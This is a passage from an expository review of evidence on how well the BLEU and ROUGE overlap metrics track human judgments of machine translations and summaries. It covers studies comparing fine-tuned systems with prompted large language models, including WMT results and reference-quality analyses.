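In the same experiment, Papineni and colleagues scored the systems with one reference per news story, picked at random from four, and got the same ranking. They concluded that a single reference per text can work as long as the references don't all come from the same translator. References that share a house style come close to breaking that condition.

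Callison-Burch and colleagues argued in 2006 that a better BLEU score is neither necessary nor sufficient for a better translation. Part of their evidence came from rule-based systems, which translate with hand-written grammars and dictionaries and tended to get low BLEU scores even when they translated well. Mathur, Baldwin and Cohn (2020) suggest in *Tangled up in BLEU* that such systems may explain why BLEU correlated poorly with human ratings in most years from 2006 to 2012 at WMT, an annual translation competition. By 2016 few teams were entering rule-based systems, and soon most entries were neural networks, for which BLEU correlated strongly with human ratings. The formula had hardly changed, so much of the improvement probably came from the entrants becoming more alike.

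*A Structured Review of the Validity of BLEU* (Reiter, 2018) covers 284 correlations between BLEU scores and human evaluations, taken from 34 papers. Reiter concluded that the evidence supports using BLEU as a diagnostic tool when developing translation systems, but not using it outside translation, on individual texts, or to test scientific hypotheses. The review does not support choosing between a fine-tuned summariser and GPT-5 on overlap scores.

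The high correlations for neural systems were also partly an artefact of outliers. Mathur and colleagues re-examined the 2019 WMT results, where BLEU correlated with human ratings at 0.97 across 22 English-to-German systems. Two of these systems were much worse than the rest. Any sensible metric gives bad systems low scores, so a few such outliers can produce a high Pearson correlation almost by themselves. Without those two, BLEU's correlation was 0.81. For English to Kazakh, removing two outliers lowered it from 0.85 to 0.58.

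One study examined how large a BLEU gap has to be before people notice it. Gains of one or two points, the size most papers reported, matched a real improvement about half the time. Even when the gap was three to five points, raters could not tell the two systems apart in about a quarter of the pairs.

The largest test was Microsoft's *To Ship or Not to Ship* (Kocmi, Federmann and colleagues, 2021), which gathered 2.3 million ratings of output from 4,380 translation systems. The raters were paid bilingual speakers who saw the original sentence but no reference translation, so they could not favour a translation for resembling the reference. BLEU gave the higher score to the system the raters preferred in 74.6% of 3,344 pairs of systems. COMET, a neural model trained to predict human ratings, did so in 83.4%. Many of those pairs were nearly tied. Among the 1,717 pairs where the raters' preference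 was statistically significant, BLEU's share rose to 88.2%. In the other 203, it gave the higher score to the system the raters liked less, by a median of 1.3 points.

In some of the rating campaigns in their data, the same people rated Microsoft's newest model, its predecessor and another company's system, which allows a more informative comparison.

| Comparison | Pairs where raters had a clear preference | BLEU chose the wrong system | COMET chose the wrong system |
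|---|---|---|---|
| Newest Microsoft model and its predecessor | 161 | 1 | 3 |
| Newest Microsoft model and another company's system | 246 | 23 | 4 |

BLEU was almost perfect within one family of models and wrong about once in eleven times across families, while COMET did about equally well on both. The within-family result may be skewed because Microsoft's developers used BLEU to decide which new models to show to raters, so a model that was better but had a lower BLEU never entered the data. Kocmi and colleagues take the result as indirect evidence that BLEU had led the developers to reject good models. They also consider that the models that passed the BLEU screening may have been easy to tell apart.

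The people who run these tests have since become more critical of BLEU. The title of the report on WMT's 2022 metrics task includes the advice "Stop Using BLEU". In *Preliminary Ranking of WMT25 General Machine Translation Systems*, Kocmi, Avramidis and colleagues (2025) ranked entries with learned metrics and LLM judges. They used the overlap metric chrF++ only for Bhojpuri and Maasai, where the newer metrics had not been shown to be reliable, and warned that chrF++ and BLEU have repeatedly correlated poorly with human judgement.

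### Summaries

The evidence for ROUGE has an extra weakness, because some of the human scores used to test it are comparisons with a reference. Lin (2004), in *ROUGE*, used data from the Document Understanding Conference (DUC), a competition sponsored by the American standards agency NIST. In the 2002 round, for example, people scored 295 single-article summaries from each of 14 systems for *coverage*, based on how much of the content of one human-written summary each contained. Lin correlated the systems' average ROUGE with their average coverage. Such a test can show that summaries sharing more words with a reference also tend to share more of its content, but not whether a summary with different content was any worse.

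Bhandari and colleagues updated this approach, using 25 neural systems and 100 articles from the news dataset CNN/DailyMail. They split each reference into short facts, about ten on average, and crowd workers marked which facts a reader could infer from each system's summary. One reference described a football match that Bayern Munich won 6–1. The summary by BART, a fine-tuned model, contained seven of the reference's 13 facts. It got no credit for reporting that the players stayed on the pitch to celebrate with supporters, and it lost a point for not mentioning that one of them used a megaphone.

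On this data, ROUGE-2 did better than the seven other metrics that Bhandari and colleagues tried. Among *abstractive* systems, which write their own sentences, it correlated highly with the human scores even when only the best few systems were compared. Results for *extractive* systems, which copy sentences, were more mixed. When the researchers combined the two types and kept only the best systems, every metric's correlation fell, and some became negative. They did no significance tests here because there were so few systems, but the pattern matches the one in translation, where overlap scores also did better on systems of one kind than on a mixture.

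Other researchers got weaker results from the same dataset. *Neural Text Summarization* (2019) found only weak correlations between ROUGE and human ratings for 13 systems on 100 articles. It also pointed out that ROUGE had earned its reputation in the DUC setting, which was very different from the one in which people now used it.

Deutsch, Dror and Roth (2022), in *Re-Examining System-Level Correlations of Automatic Summarization Evaluation Metrics*, tested how much of the agreement came from pairs of systems that were easy to tell apart. They used the 25 systems from Bhandari and colleagues and another 16 from the SummEval dataset. Over all pairs, ROUGE-1 reached a τ of 0.73 on the first set and 0.45 on the second, so it ordered roughly 86% and 72% of pairs as people did. They then kept only the pairs whose scores were within half a point of each other, which was the average improvement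 that papers on this dataset reported. The τ values dropped to 0.0 and 0.08, about what random ordering would give. The SummEval result rests on only about 24 pairs, and Deutsch and colleagues warn that the human ratings may not be precise enough to separate systems that close.

They also found large gaps in score much more trustworthy. They call it unsurprising that ROUGE orders systems correctly when five to ten points separate them, and most of its overall correlation comes from such pairs. Fine-tuned models often lead general-purpose ones by at least that much.

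### Applying the old results to a new kind of system

So a reader who sees a fine-tuned model ten ROUGE points ahead of a prompted one could argue as follows:

1. Among past systems, a much higher overlap score usually went with higher human ratings.
2. Those systems had all learned from references like the ones used to score them.
3. The new comparison is of the same kind.

Therefore the fine-tuned model probably writes better text.

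The evidence for (1) is decent when the gap is large. Claim (2) is true of the CNN/DailyMail systems, which were trained on that dataset's bullet points. It is only roughly true in translation, where systems learn from many translators' work, but the rule-based systems that BLEU underrated were the ones that had not learned from human translations at all. When all the systems have learned the same style, the $s_i$ terms in the model above are similar, so a large gap mostly reflects a difference in quality.

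But (3) is false when one of the models was not trained on the dataset's references. Its $s_i$ may be many points lower than the others', and no earlier experiment with only fine-tuned systems could have measured that difference, because all of those systems had been trained on the references.

The following figures are invented to show the effect.

| System | ROUGE | Human score (0–100) |
|---|---|---|
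| Fine-tuned 1 | 30 | 50 |
| Fine-tuned 2 | 32 | 55 |
| Fine-tuned 3 | 34 | 60 |
| Fine-tuned 4 | 36 | 65 |
| Fine-tuned 5 | 38 | 70 |
| General-purpose | 25 | 80 |

Among the five fine-tuned systems, the correlation between ROUGE and the raters' scores is 1.00. Each extra ROUGE point goes with 2.5 more points from the raters, so a researcher who validated ROUGE on these systems alone would have good reason to trust it. If the same relationship held for the general-purpose model, its ROUGE of 25 would correspond to a rating of 37.5. The raters gave it 80, and including it lowers the correlation to −0.20.

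The original validation was sound. ROUGE still orders ten of the 15 pairs correctly, and all five mistakes involve the general-purpose model. Even a large score gap doesn't make the ranking reliable here, since the model people like best scores 13 points below the best fine-tuned system, a bigger margin than the ones Deutsch and colleagues considered safe.

The raters could equally have given the general-purpose model 37.5, and the correlation would then have stayed at 1.00. The results for the five fine-tuned systems would have been the same in either case, so their perfect correlation is no evidence for either outcome. Someone has to rate the general-purpose model's outputs to find out.

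### What the scores are still good for

BLEU and ROUGE became popular for good reasons, including the time that human evaluation takes. Lin estimated that even a simple manual evaluation on the scale of DUC would take more than 3,000 hours of human work. In *LLM-based NLG Evaluation*, Gao, Hu and colleagues (2025) call overlap metrics far from satisfactory, but say that developers still need some kind of automatic metric because human evaluation is so expensive.

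Overlap scores are also repeatable. With the same software and settings, the same outputs and references always give the same score, and anyone can check which words produced it. When Deutsch and colleagues drew new random samples of articles and ranked the systems again, the rankings by automatic metrics on the full test set of 11,490 articles hardly changed. But human rankings based on 100 articles agreed with each other at a τ of 0.8 to 0.85 at best.

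The scores do carry information about close variants of one system, as BLEU's single mistake in 161 Microsoft comparisons suggests, even after allowing for the selection problem. If a fine-tuned model's BLEU falls by five points after someone changes the data-cleaning script, something has probably broken. A half-point rise means very little on its own, though Deutsch and colleagues think that many small rises over the years, some of them illusory, add up to better systems on average.

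However, "close variants" has to mean versions with the same exposure to the references. When Xiong and colleagues added an example to GPT-4o's prompt, its BLEU rose far more than its ratings. BLEU can therefore mislead a team that uses it to tune prompts, even for a single model.

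## What happened when people judged the summaries?

*News Summarization and Evaluation in the Era of GPT-3* (Goyal, Li and Durrett, 2022) used ROUGE to score summaries from fine-tuned models and a general-purpose model, and also asked readers which summaries they preferred. The fine-tuned models scored higher on ROUGE, but readers preferred the general-purpose model's summaries.

Goyal and colleagues' main fine-tuned system was BRIO, which had the best reported results on two news datasets. They used one version trained on CNN/DailyMail, whose references are the newspapers' bullet points, and another trained on XSum, which pairs BBC articles with one-sentence summaries. They also tested T0, a model trained on many language tasks at once, including both of these datasets. The general-purpose model was a 175-billion-parameter version of GPT-3 that OpenAI had trained further to follow instructions.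 Its prompt contained the article and a request to summarise it in three sentences for CNN or one for the BBC. The sentence count was the only information about the reference style in the prompt, and GPT-3 kept to it 98% of the time.

The human comparison used 100 CNN and 100 BBC articles from the spring of 2022, to avoid articles that GPT-3 might have been trained on. Three people judged the summaries of each article, Americans for CNN and Britons for the BBC. They saw all three summaries, picked the best and the worst (ties were allowed) and wrote down why. They were given no definition of quality and were told to think of what they would like to see while browsing the web. The ROUGE-L scores in the table come from 500 articles in each dataset's standard test set, and the percentages are based on majority votes.

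| System | CNN: best | CNN: worst | CNN: ROUGE-L | BBC: best | BBC: worst | XSum: ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| BRIO | 36% | 24% | 31.4 | 20% | 56% | 41.0 |
| T0 | 8% | 67% | 28.5 | 30% | 29% | 35.8 |
| GPT-3 | 58% | 9% | 24.7 | 57% | 15% | 20.6 |

On the BBC articles (XSum), the readers' order is exactly the reverse of the ROUGE-L order. On CNN, ROUGE-L matched the readers' order for one of the three pairs of systems, BRIO over T0. BRIO's ROUGE-L lead over GPT-3 is almost seven points on CNN and more than twenty on XSum. Deutsch and colleagues had found gaps of that size trustworthy among systems trained on the same references.

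The summaries differed as one would expect from the models' training. For a CNN article on mortgage rates, BRIO opened with that week's average rate to two decimal places, copied word for word from the article. GPT-3 wrote that rates had slipped but were well above last year's, that buyers were struggling, and that the Federal Reserve would probably raise interest rates again. BRIO's wording also varied more with the dataset. In its CNN summaries, 12% of the words did not occur in the article, compared with 25% in its BBC summaries, because the reference summaries in XSum, the BBC dataset, paraphrase far more than CNN's do. GPT-3's figure was 16% on both datasets.

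### Problems with the comparison

The votes and the ROUGE scores come from different articles, which weakens the comparison. People judged summaries of news from 2022, but ROUGE requires reference summaries, so its scores come from the old test sets. Perhaps GPT-3 was better on new articles and worse on old ones.

Jain, Keshava and colleagues (2023) removed most of this doubt for CNN in *Multi-Dimensional Evaluation of Text Summarization with In-Context Learning*. They had three annotators rate the same three systems' summaries of 100 test articles that Goyal and colleagues had scored. The annotators rated each summary from 1 to 5 on coherence, factual consistency, fluency and relevance.

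| System | Average rating | Relevance | ROUGE-L |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3 | 4.80 | 4.65 | 22.1 |
| BRIO | 4.65 | 4.48 | 28.2 |
| T0 | 4.27 | 3.68 | 26.6 |

Human ratings and ROUGE scores still disagree when both are based on the same summaries. GPT-3 led on all four rating scales, but its average was only 0.15 above BRIO's, so the safe conclusion is that its summaries were no worse than BRIO's, even though they scored six points lower on ROUGE. The T0 result is stronger evidence. People rated T0's summaries almost a full point lower than GPT-3's for relevance, but T0's ROUGE-L score was four and a half points higher.

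The BBC half of the study has a separate problem, because models trained on XSum learn to summarise articles with their openings missing. XSum was built by automatically removing the first sentence of each article and using it as the reference summary. When BRIO got complete BBC articles, about 30% of its outputs were useless, such as "All images: Strule Shared Education Campus" for a story about a delayed school project. Goyal and colleagues repaired these by hand, first looking for a better candidate among BRIO's ten most probable outputs. If there was none, they deleted the article's first sentence and ran BRIO again, which often produced false statements.

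The repairs presumably helped BRIO, since readers are unlikely to have preferred the caption, but BRIO still came last. The repairs also show that ROUGE and the readers' ratings measured different tasks. BRIO's ROUGE score of 41.0 on XSum measures how well it guesses a missing opening sentence from the rest of the story, while the readers wanted a summary of the whole story. Some of the twenty-point gap on XSum therefore comes from how the dataset was built, so the CNN result is better evidence about ROUGE itself.

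Readers also often disagreed with each other. All three agreed on GPT-3 for fewer than 30% of the articles, and at least one liked the runner-up best (BRIO for CNN, T0 for the BBC) on more than 60%. GPT-3's lead over the runner-up was still statistically significant on both sets, but a reader who likes short, dense summaries full of names and figures might well have picked BRIO.

GPT-3's summaries were nine words longer on average, which could explain part of the preference. Goyal and colleagues measured the correlation between GPT-3's margin in votes and the number of extra words in its summary, and found 0.17 for CNN and 0.02 for the BBC. Length is therefore unlikely to be the main cause. People could still have preferred slightly fuller summaries in general, but that would have helped GPT-3 about equally on every article and so wouldn't show up in the correlation.

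They also point out that OpenAI trained later versions of GPT-3 on human preferences, and that this training may have included summaries. If so, GPT-3 was trained to produce summaries that raters like, much as BRIO was trained to match references. This matters for whether prompting beats fine-tuning in general, but it matters less here, because a summary that people prefer should not score seven points lower, whatever the reason they prefer it.

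### Fine-tuned models away from their own dataset

If BRIO and T0 scored higher on ROUGE because they had seen similar references, that advantage should vanish on a dataset they had never trained on. Goyal and colleagues' results allow a test of this for T0, whose training had included three of the four datasets they tested but not Newsroom, another collection of news summaries. The table gives ROUGE-L scores and includes PEGASUS, an older summariser, fine-tuned on each dataset.

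| Dataset | PEGASUS | T0 | GPT-3 | T0's lead over GPT-3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CNN | 28.2 | 28.5 | 24.7 | +3.8 |
| DailyMail | 36.7 | 34.0 | 28.1 | +5.9 |
| XSum | 39.6 | 35.8 | 20.6 | +15.2 |
| Newsroom | 35.7 | 21.4 | 22.2 | −0.8 |

T0 scored higher than GPT-3 on every dataset whose references it had trained on, and slightly lower on Newsroom, where neither model had trained on the references. Newsroom's references are not unusually hard to match, since PEGASUS, which had trained on them, scored 13.5 points above GPT-3.

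This is one dataset, and Newsroom may differ from the others in some way that hurt T0. The readers in the study also didn't judge any Newsroom summaries, so this result shows where the points came from but not which summaries were better. Still, it is hard to think of another explanation that fits all four rows as well.

In a later study, the general-purpose models got the higher ROUGE scores, which seems at first to contradict the whole argument. *Consistency Evaluation of News Article Summaries* (Gilhuly and Shahzad, 2025) compared seven summarisers on 6,370 short BBC articles from the XL-Sum dataset. Two were small models fine-tuned for summarising, T5-small and BART-large, and four were prompted models that had been trained to follow instructions.

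| System | ROUGE-1 | ROUGE-L | Average length (words) |
|---|---|---|---|
| T5-small | 0.214 | 0.140 | 45.2 |
| BART-large | 0.216 | 0.139 | 51.0 |
| Mistral-7B | 0.255 | 0.176 | 52.5 |
| Llama3-8B | 0.250 | 0.171 | 61.5 |
| Falcon-40B | 0.242 | 0.172 | 66.0 |
| GPT-3.5 | 0.267 | 0.188 | 39.0 |
| References | – | – | 20.6 |

(The seventh, a program that copies an article's two most central sentences, scored 0.133 on both.)

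The training data of the two small models explains this. BART-large had trained on CNN/DailyMail, whose reference summaries have three or four sentences, while those in XL-Sum usually have one or two. The makers of the T5-small model have not disclosed its training data. Neither model is known to have trained on XL-Sum, so "fine-tuned" here means fine-tuned on other data. Similarly, T0 is not known to have trained on Newsroom.

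The prompted models also had a small advantage. They were told to write one or two sentences, about the length of the references, while the two small models don't take instructions. GPT-3.5 wrote the shortest summaries of the seven systems and gained the most from this. But length can't fully explain the scores, since Falcon-40B wrote the longest summaries and still outscored BART-large. GPT-3.5's average also covers a slightly different set of articles, because Microsoft's content filter blocked 388 of them, mostly reports of violent crime.

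Gilhuly and Shahzad used no human raters, so their ROUGE scores can't show whether GPT-3.5's summaries were better than BART-large's. Their study does show that when a fine-tuned model beats GPT on ROUGE, or the reverse, readers need to know which references the fine-tuned model was trained on to interpret the result.

Goyal and colleagues found a related weakness when they asked for summaries about one person or organisation named in the article. No large dataset of such summaries existed, so CTRLSum, a version of BART fine-tuned for this task, had been trained on question-answering data. In about 70% of 200 cases, most readers preferred GPT-3's summary, mainly because it explained the context before discussing that person or organisation.

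### Are the references worth matching?

The readers in Goyal and colleagues' study did not see the reference summaries. If they had seen them and preferred them to all the models' summaries, one could still defend ROUGE as a measure of how close a summary is to a good one.

Sottana, Liang and colleagues (2023), in *Evaluation Metrics in the Era of GPT-4*, had raters score the references as well as the models' outputs. For summarising, they used articles from the CNN/DailyMail test set and three models, none of them fine-tuned on that dataset alone. T0pp is a variant of T0, so it had probably been trained on CNN/DailyMail among many other datasets. GPT-3 and ChatGPT were given only an instruction. The ROUGE score here is the geometric mean of ROUGE-1, ROUGE-2 and ROUGE-L. Three raters with degrees in English scored the summaries of 100 articles, and the researchers turned each rater's average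 scores into a ranking from 1 (best) to 4 (worst). The ranks below are averages over the three raters.

| Source | ROUGE, 3,000 articles | ROUGE, the 100 rated articles | Relevance | Fluency | Coherence | Consistency |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| T0pp | 28.8 | 31.6 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 3.00 | 2.83 |
| GPT-3 | 24.2 | 27.2 | 1.67 | 1.67 | 2.00 | 2.17 |
| ChatGPT | 23.8 | 25.7 | 1.33 | 1.33 | 1.00 | 1.00 |
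| The references | – | – | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 | 4.00 |

The raters again ranked the three models in the reverse of their ROUGE order. Surprisingly, every rater also put the references last on every scale, so a summary earned ROUGE points in this test for resembling the text that the raters liked least. The references did worst on fluency, where one rater gave them an average of 1.87 out of 5, compared with 4.82 for ChatGPT, perhaps because they are a newspaper's bullet points run together as a paragraph. They scored better on factual consistency, with averages between 3.73 and 4.48.

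Ranks don't show how large the differences are, and some were tiny. On consistency, one rater gave ChatGPT 4.89 and both other models 4.83. The study was also small, with three raters and 100 articles. Sottana and colleagues chose T0pp as the open model for the human test because of its ROUGE score, which probably exaggerates the disagreement between ROUGE and the raters. Flan-UL2, another open model, scored 23.8, the same as ChatGPT, but the raters never saw its summaries. The researchers also chose the prompts and settings by the automatic scores, which might have held back any of the models. None of these limitations explains why the references came last.

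The same raters judged two other tasks. The pattern was similar for sentence simplification. ChatGPT had the lowest score on SARI, the usual overlap metric for simplification, but the best ranks for fluency and simplicity. Flan-T5 had the highest SARI score and the best rank for preserving meaning, largely because it often returned the sentence unchanged.

The results for grammar correction were different. All three raters ranked ChatGPT first for leaving the fewest errors, but it came last or next to last for keeping the meaning and for avoiding unnecessary changes. Under the instructions, "I wentt at Rome for my birthday" should become "I went to Rome for my birthday", and "I decided to go to Rome" changes too much. On the rated sentences, ChatGPT scored 38.0 on the standard metric, which compares a system's edits with the reference's edits, and the model OPT-IML scored 45.0. The raters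 also preferred OPT-IML on two of the three scales. When the task is to change as little as possible, a system that strays from the reference may have done the task badly, in which case its lower score is partly deserved.

Other evidence counts against the scraped news references too. Gilhuly and Shahzad had GPT-3.5 split each summary into separate facts and check them against the article. In the models' summaries, 85% to 90% of the facts passed, compared with 69% in the XL-Sum references. A language model is not a neutral checker of other language models, and GPT-3.5 was also checking its own summaries. But the people who built XL-Sum had reviewed some of its English summaries by hand and found information that the article did not support in 37% of them. Gilhuly and Shahzad then ran their check on carefully written human summaries of news, and 86% of the facts passed, within the models'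 range.

A fact in a summary can be correct even if the article doesn't support it. A BBC journalist who writes the summary knows things that the article leaves out, and may be trying to make people click. Readers may welcome the extra facts. But a model trained on these articles and summaries learns to add facts too, and when readers ranked BRIO's BBC summaries last, they complained most about misleading or incorrect information.

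### Where human summaries still win

The CNN/DailyMail and BBC references are poor, at least beside what a language model could write by 2023, but this doesn't show that models write better summaries than people. *Summarization is Not Dead Yet* (Liu, Whitehouse and colleagues, 2026) reviews the studies behind that idea and tests it again. One of the studies it discusses, *Benchmarking Large Language Models for News Summarization* (Zhang, Ladhak and colleagues, 2024), used new references by professional freelance writers. The models had beaten bullet points scraped from a website, but their summaries were only broadly comparable to the freelancers'.

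In their own test, Liu and colleagues used much newer models: GPT-5.4, Claude Opus 4.6, Gemini 3.1 Pro, Qwen3.5 and Kimi-K2.5. They did not train the models on the test's five datasets, but gave each model a detailed instruction. The datasets are very different from short news stories. CNNSum (unrelated to the broadcaster CNN) contains Chinese web novels with synopses by human editors. The others cover research papers retold for the public, groups of news articles about one event, recorded conference talks, and European Union laws in 24 languages with their official summaries.

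Raters saw each source with six summaries in random order, without knowing that a person had written one of them. They scored each summary from 1 to 5 on informativeness, faithfulness, coherence and conciseness, then ranked all six overall. Three raters did this for each of 1,820 sources. Of 787 candidates, 167 qualified as raters by passing a test that required their scores to agree with those of an expert with a doctorate in the field.

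Raters ranked the human reference above each model in 66% to 90% of comparisons. They scored it 0.17 to 0.51 points higher than the models on informativeness and faithfulness, but 0.13 to 0.25 points lower than GPT-5.4 and Claude on coherence.

Since the published references may have been in the models' training data, Liu and colleagues also had 81 people write 120 new summaries from the same instructions the models received, with up to two hours for each and no AI tools. On all five datasets, the human lead on informativeness and faithfulness was slightly larger with these summaries than with the published references. On the science papers, the lead in informativeness went from 0.34 to 0.43, though with 24 summaries per dataset the size of that change means little.

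Differences between the models can't easily explain why these results conflict with the earlier ones, because the 2026 models are far better than GPT-3 and ChatGPT were. Liu and colleagues blame the earlier method, saying that a rater who gives one overall verdict may be swayed by fluency and miss what a summary leaves out. That is plausible for Goyal and colleagues' readers, who were choosing what they would like to see on the web, but not for Sottana and colleagues' raters, who scored relevance and consistency separately and still put the references last. Liu and colleagues' own win rates also come from overall rankings, so the split into four scales can't be the whole explanation, though scoring informativeness first may have made their raters think harder about it when they ranked.

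The material probably matters more. CNN and BBC stories in the test sets average a few hundred words, so a model can hardly miss the point, while a web novel can exceed a hundred thousand characters. When Liu and colleagues divided the science papers by length, the human lead in informativeness was 0.18 on the shortest third and 0.54 on the longest. Those two figures come from language models acting as judges, whose reliability is a separate question. The references differ too. People wrote the official summaries of EU laws because readers needed them, whereas a script produced the XSum references by removing the first sentence of each article and using it as the summary.

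Well-written summaries can contain errors that readers would not notice without the source. Liu and colleagues asked the five models to write an abstract of the researchers' own paper, and every abstract contained at least one mistake. GPT-5.4 wrote that the study corrected for judges' preference for long answers, but the study had actually corrected for the order in which judges saw the answers. Claude named the wrong statistic for agreement between raters and gave the number of linguistic measures as eight instead of seven.

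The claim that references are poor therefore holds for particular datasets. The evidence is clearest for CNN/DailyMail and XSum, which are among the datasets on which researchers have most often reported ROUGE, but not among the five that Liu and colleagues tested. Where the references are good, a text that resembles them at least resembles something people like, though a good paraphrase will still get a lower ROUGE score.

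These results also give no direct evidence about small models. All five systems that Liu and colleagues tested were large general-purpose models, and they note that models fine-tuned for summarising might show a different mix of strengths. A careful human beats GPT-5.4, but a small model trained on such people's summaries might not, though it would at least have better texts to learn from than BRIO had. Goyal and colleagues, whose study damaged the reputation of fine-tuned summarisers, still thought that one trained on a large set of summaries somebody wanted to imitate might beat GPT-3.

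## Does the same thing happen in translation?

Translation is a harder test of the argument because translators of the same sentence have to convey the same content. Their wording can vary less than that of summarisers, who may choose different facts. BRIO learned from bullet points in the same newspapers that supplied its ROUGE references, whereas a dedicated translation system learns from millions of sentence pairs by many translators, and the test references usually come from someone else. If GPT scores lower on BLEU without translating any worse, one dataset's house style can't fully explain the lower score.

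### GPT against dedicated systems in 2023

Soon after ChatGPT appeared, Hendy, Abdelrehim and colleagues at Microsoft compared three GPT models with the best entries at WMT, the annual translation competition, in *How Good Are GPT Models at Machine Translation?* (2023). The WMT systems had trained on large, curated collections of sentence pairs. The GPT models had learned mainly from single-language text, much of it English, and in the experiment below they received only an instruction to translate.

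The table shows results for text-davinci-003, a version of GPT-3.5. COMET-22 and COMETkiwi are versions of COMET, a metric learned from human ratings. COMET-22 uses a reference translation, while COMETkiwi uses only the original sentence and the translation being scored.

| Direction | BLEU, best entry | BLEU, GPT | COMET-22, best entry | COMET-22, GPT | COMETkiwi, best entry | COMETkiwi, GPT |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
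| German to English | 33.4 | 30.9 | 85.0 | 84.8 | 81.4 | 81.2 |
| English to German | 38.4 | 31.8 | 87.2 | 85.6 | 83.6 | 82.8 |
| Chinese to English | 33.5 | 25.0 | 81.0 | 81.6 | 77.7 | 78.9 |
| English to Chinese | 44.8 | 38.3 | 86.7 | 85.8 | 82.0 | 81.3 |
| Russian to English | 45.1 | 38.5 | 86.0 | 84.8 | 81.7 | 81.1 |
| English to Russian | 32.4 | 27.5 | 89.5 | 86.7 | 84.4 | 82.2 |
| French to German | 64.8 | 42.5 | 89.5 | 84.6 | 80.7 | 77.9 |
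| German to French | 58.4 | 35.6 | 85.7 | 78.5 | 79.5 | 76.1 |

GPT trailed on BLEU in all eight directions. From Chinese to English it was 8.5 points behind, yet it led on both COMET metrics. In the other five directions that involve English, it was 0.2 to 2.8 points behind on COMET-22. The older text-davinci-002 was 6.9 points behind the best Chinese–English entry, so a gap of less than a point is small by comparison. Hendy and colleagues note that Google's PaLM, with 540 billion parameters, had shown the same drop on overlap metrics.

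The results for the two directions without English look odd. The best French–German entry reached a BLEU of 64.8, nearly twice the best German–English score, and translations rarely match a human reference that closely. The human translators may have edited a machine's output instead of starting from scratch, but that is a guess. GPT probably did translate worse in these directions, since it was 4.9 and 7.2 points behind on COMET-22. Those gaps shrink to 2.8 and 3.4 on COMETkiwi, which ignores the reference. In every direction, GPT did at least as well relative to the best entry on COMETkiwi as on COMET-22. Learned metrics may therefore have some reference bias too, though the two metrics are separate models and a point on one may not equal a point on the other.

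### Translations that stray from the original's words

Some of the same researchers then studied how GPT's translations differ. *Do GPTs Produce Less Literal Translations?* (Raunak, Menezes and colleagues, 2023) examines how closely a translation follows the words and word order of the original. Its opening example is the sentence "He survived by the skin of his teeth." A dedicated translation system produced *Il a survécu par la peau de ses dents*, a word-for-word translation that loses the idiom's meaning. GPT-3 produced *Il a survécu de justesse*, "he narrowly survived".

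They used two measures, both based on a word alignment, in which a neural model pairs words of the original with their translations. The first, *unaligned source words*, counts the words of the original left unpaired. "Skin" is paired in the literal French sentence but not in GPT-3's. The second, *non-monotonicity*, measures changes in word order. If each pair is plotted with its position in the original on one axis and its position in the translation on the other, a translation that keeps the original order follows the diagonal. The measure grows as the pairs move away from that line.

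Changes in word order lower BLEU scores sharply. Raunak and colleagues give two German versions of the headline "Time is running out for Iran nuclear deal, Germany says". Microsoft's dedicated system, Microsoft Translator, kept the order: *Die Zeit für das Atomabkommen mit dem Iran läuft ab, sagt Deutschland*. GPT moved Germany to the front: *Deutschland sagt, die Zeit für das iranische Atomabkommen läuft ab*. Both are good German. If a human translator had written the Microsoft version, nine of GPT's ten words would match it, but only four of its nine bigrams, two of its eight trigrams and one of its seven four-word sequences. With the brevity penalty, GPT's BLEU would be 0.28. If the human had written GPT's version, Microsoft's would also score 0.28. BLEU therefore favours the system whose word-order habits match the human translator's.

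On the WMT test sets, GPT models left more source words unaligned than dedicated translation systems did, though both scored similarly on a learned metric that uses no reference translation. The GPT models also changed the word order more when translating out of English, but the word-order results were less consistent for translation into English.

Raunak and colleagues checked the measures against human judgment. For each of six language pairs, a bilingual annotator compared Microsoft Translator's and text-davinci-003's translations of 100 sentences and judged which translation of each sentence was more literal.

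| Direction | Microsoft Translator more literal | GPT more literal | Equal |
|---|---|---|---|
| English to German | 52 | 32 | 16 |
| English to Chinese | 42 | 32 | 24 |
| English to Russian | 41 | 37 | 22 |
| German to English | 48 | 26 | 26 |
| Chinese to English | 42 | 38 | 20 |
| Russian to English | 52 | 28 | 20 |

The annotators found the dedicated system more literal in every translation direction, by 277 to 193 overall, though the margins of four in English–Russian and Chinese–English could easily be chance. GPT was more literal about a third of the time, so this average tendency can't predict which system will translate a given sentence more literally.

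Freer translations aren't always better. In another experiment, the researchers built English sentences around idioms, names or random descriptive phrases such as "large cake on plate", and translated them into German with text-davinci-002 and Microsoft Translator. The GPT model left more source words unaligned for all three kinds. On the learned metric, it scored 5.9 points higher than Microsoft Translator for the idioms, which have to be reworded, but 1.5 points lower for the names and 2.5 points lower for the descriptive phrases, which don't need rewording.

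Raunak and colleagues claim only a tendency, because nobody has a well-tested measure of literalness. They also note that more specific instructions might make GPT translate differently. An unaligned word can also be one the model skipped, so they compared systems of similar quality. They suggest two possible causes but test neither. Dedicated systems may learn literalness from their training pairs, which include a lot of word-for-word web text and the output of older translation programs. Or a model that learned to translate without being trained specifically for it may do so in a different, more abstract way.

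The study also doesn't measure how much of the BLEU gap comes from literalness. A system trained on translations plausibly shares the references' literal style, but the study didn't score the GPT outputs before and after making them more literal to see how much BLEU changed.

### WMT25, where the ranking did not use BLEU

By 2025 the two kinds of system had become more alike. All but one of the outside teams at WMT25 used a large language model, and most had fine-tuned one. A typical comparison was now between an LLM of 7 to 27 billion parameters with extra training in translation and a much larger one that was given only instructions.

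*Findings of the WMT25 General Machine Translation Shared Task* (Kocmi, Artemova and colleagues, 2025) covers 60 systems and 30 language pairs. Teams submitted 36 of the systems, and the organisers added the other 24, mostly general-purpose LLMs. A *constrained* track admitted only models with openly released weights and at most 20 billion parameters.

The organisers first ranked the entries automatically. For most language pairs, they averaged the scores from two learned metrics that use references, one that doesn't, and two LLM judges (GPT-4.1 and Cohere's Command A) working without references. They did not use BLEU. For 16 of the pairs, people then rated a selection of the systems. In 14 of these, translators, linguists or paid bilingual speakers marked the errors in each paragraph and gave it a score from 0 to 100. They marked and scored the human translation in the same way.

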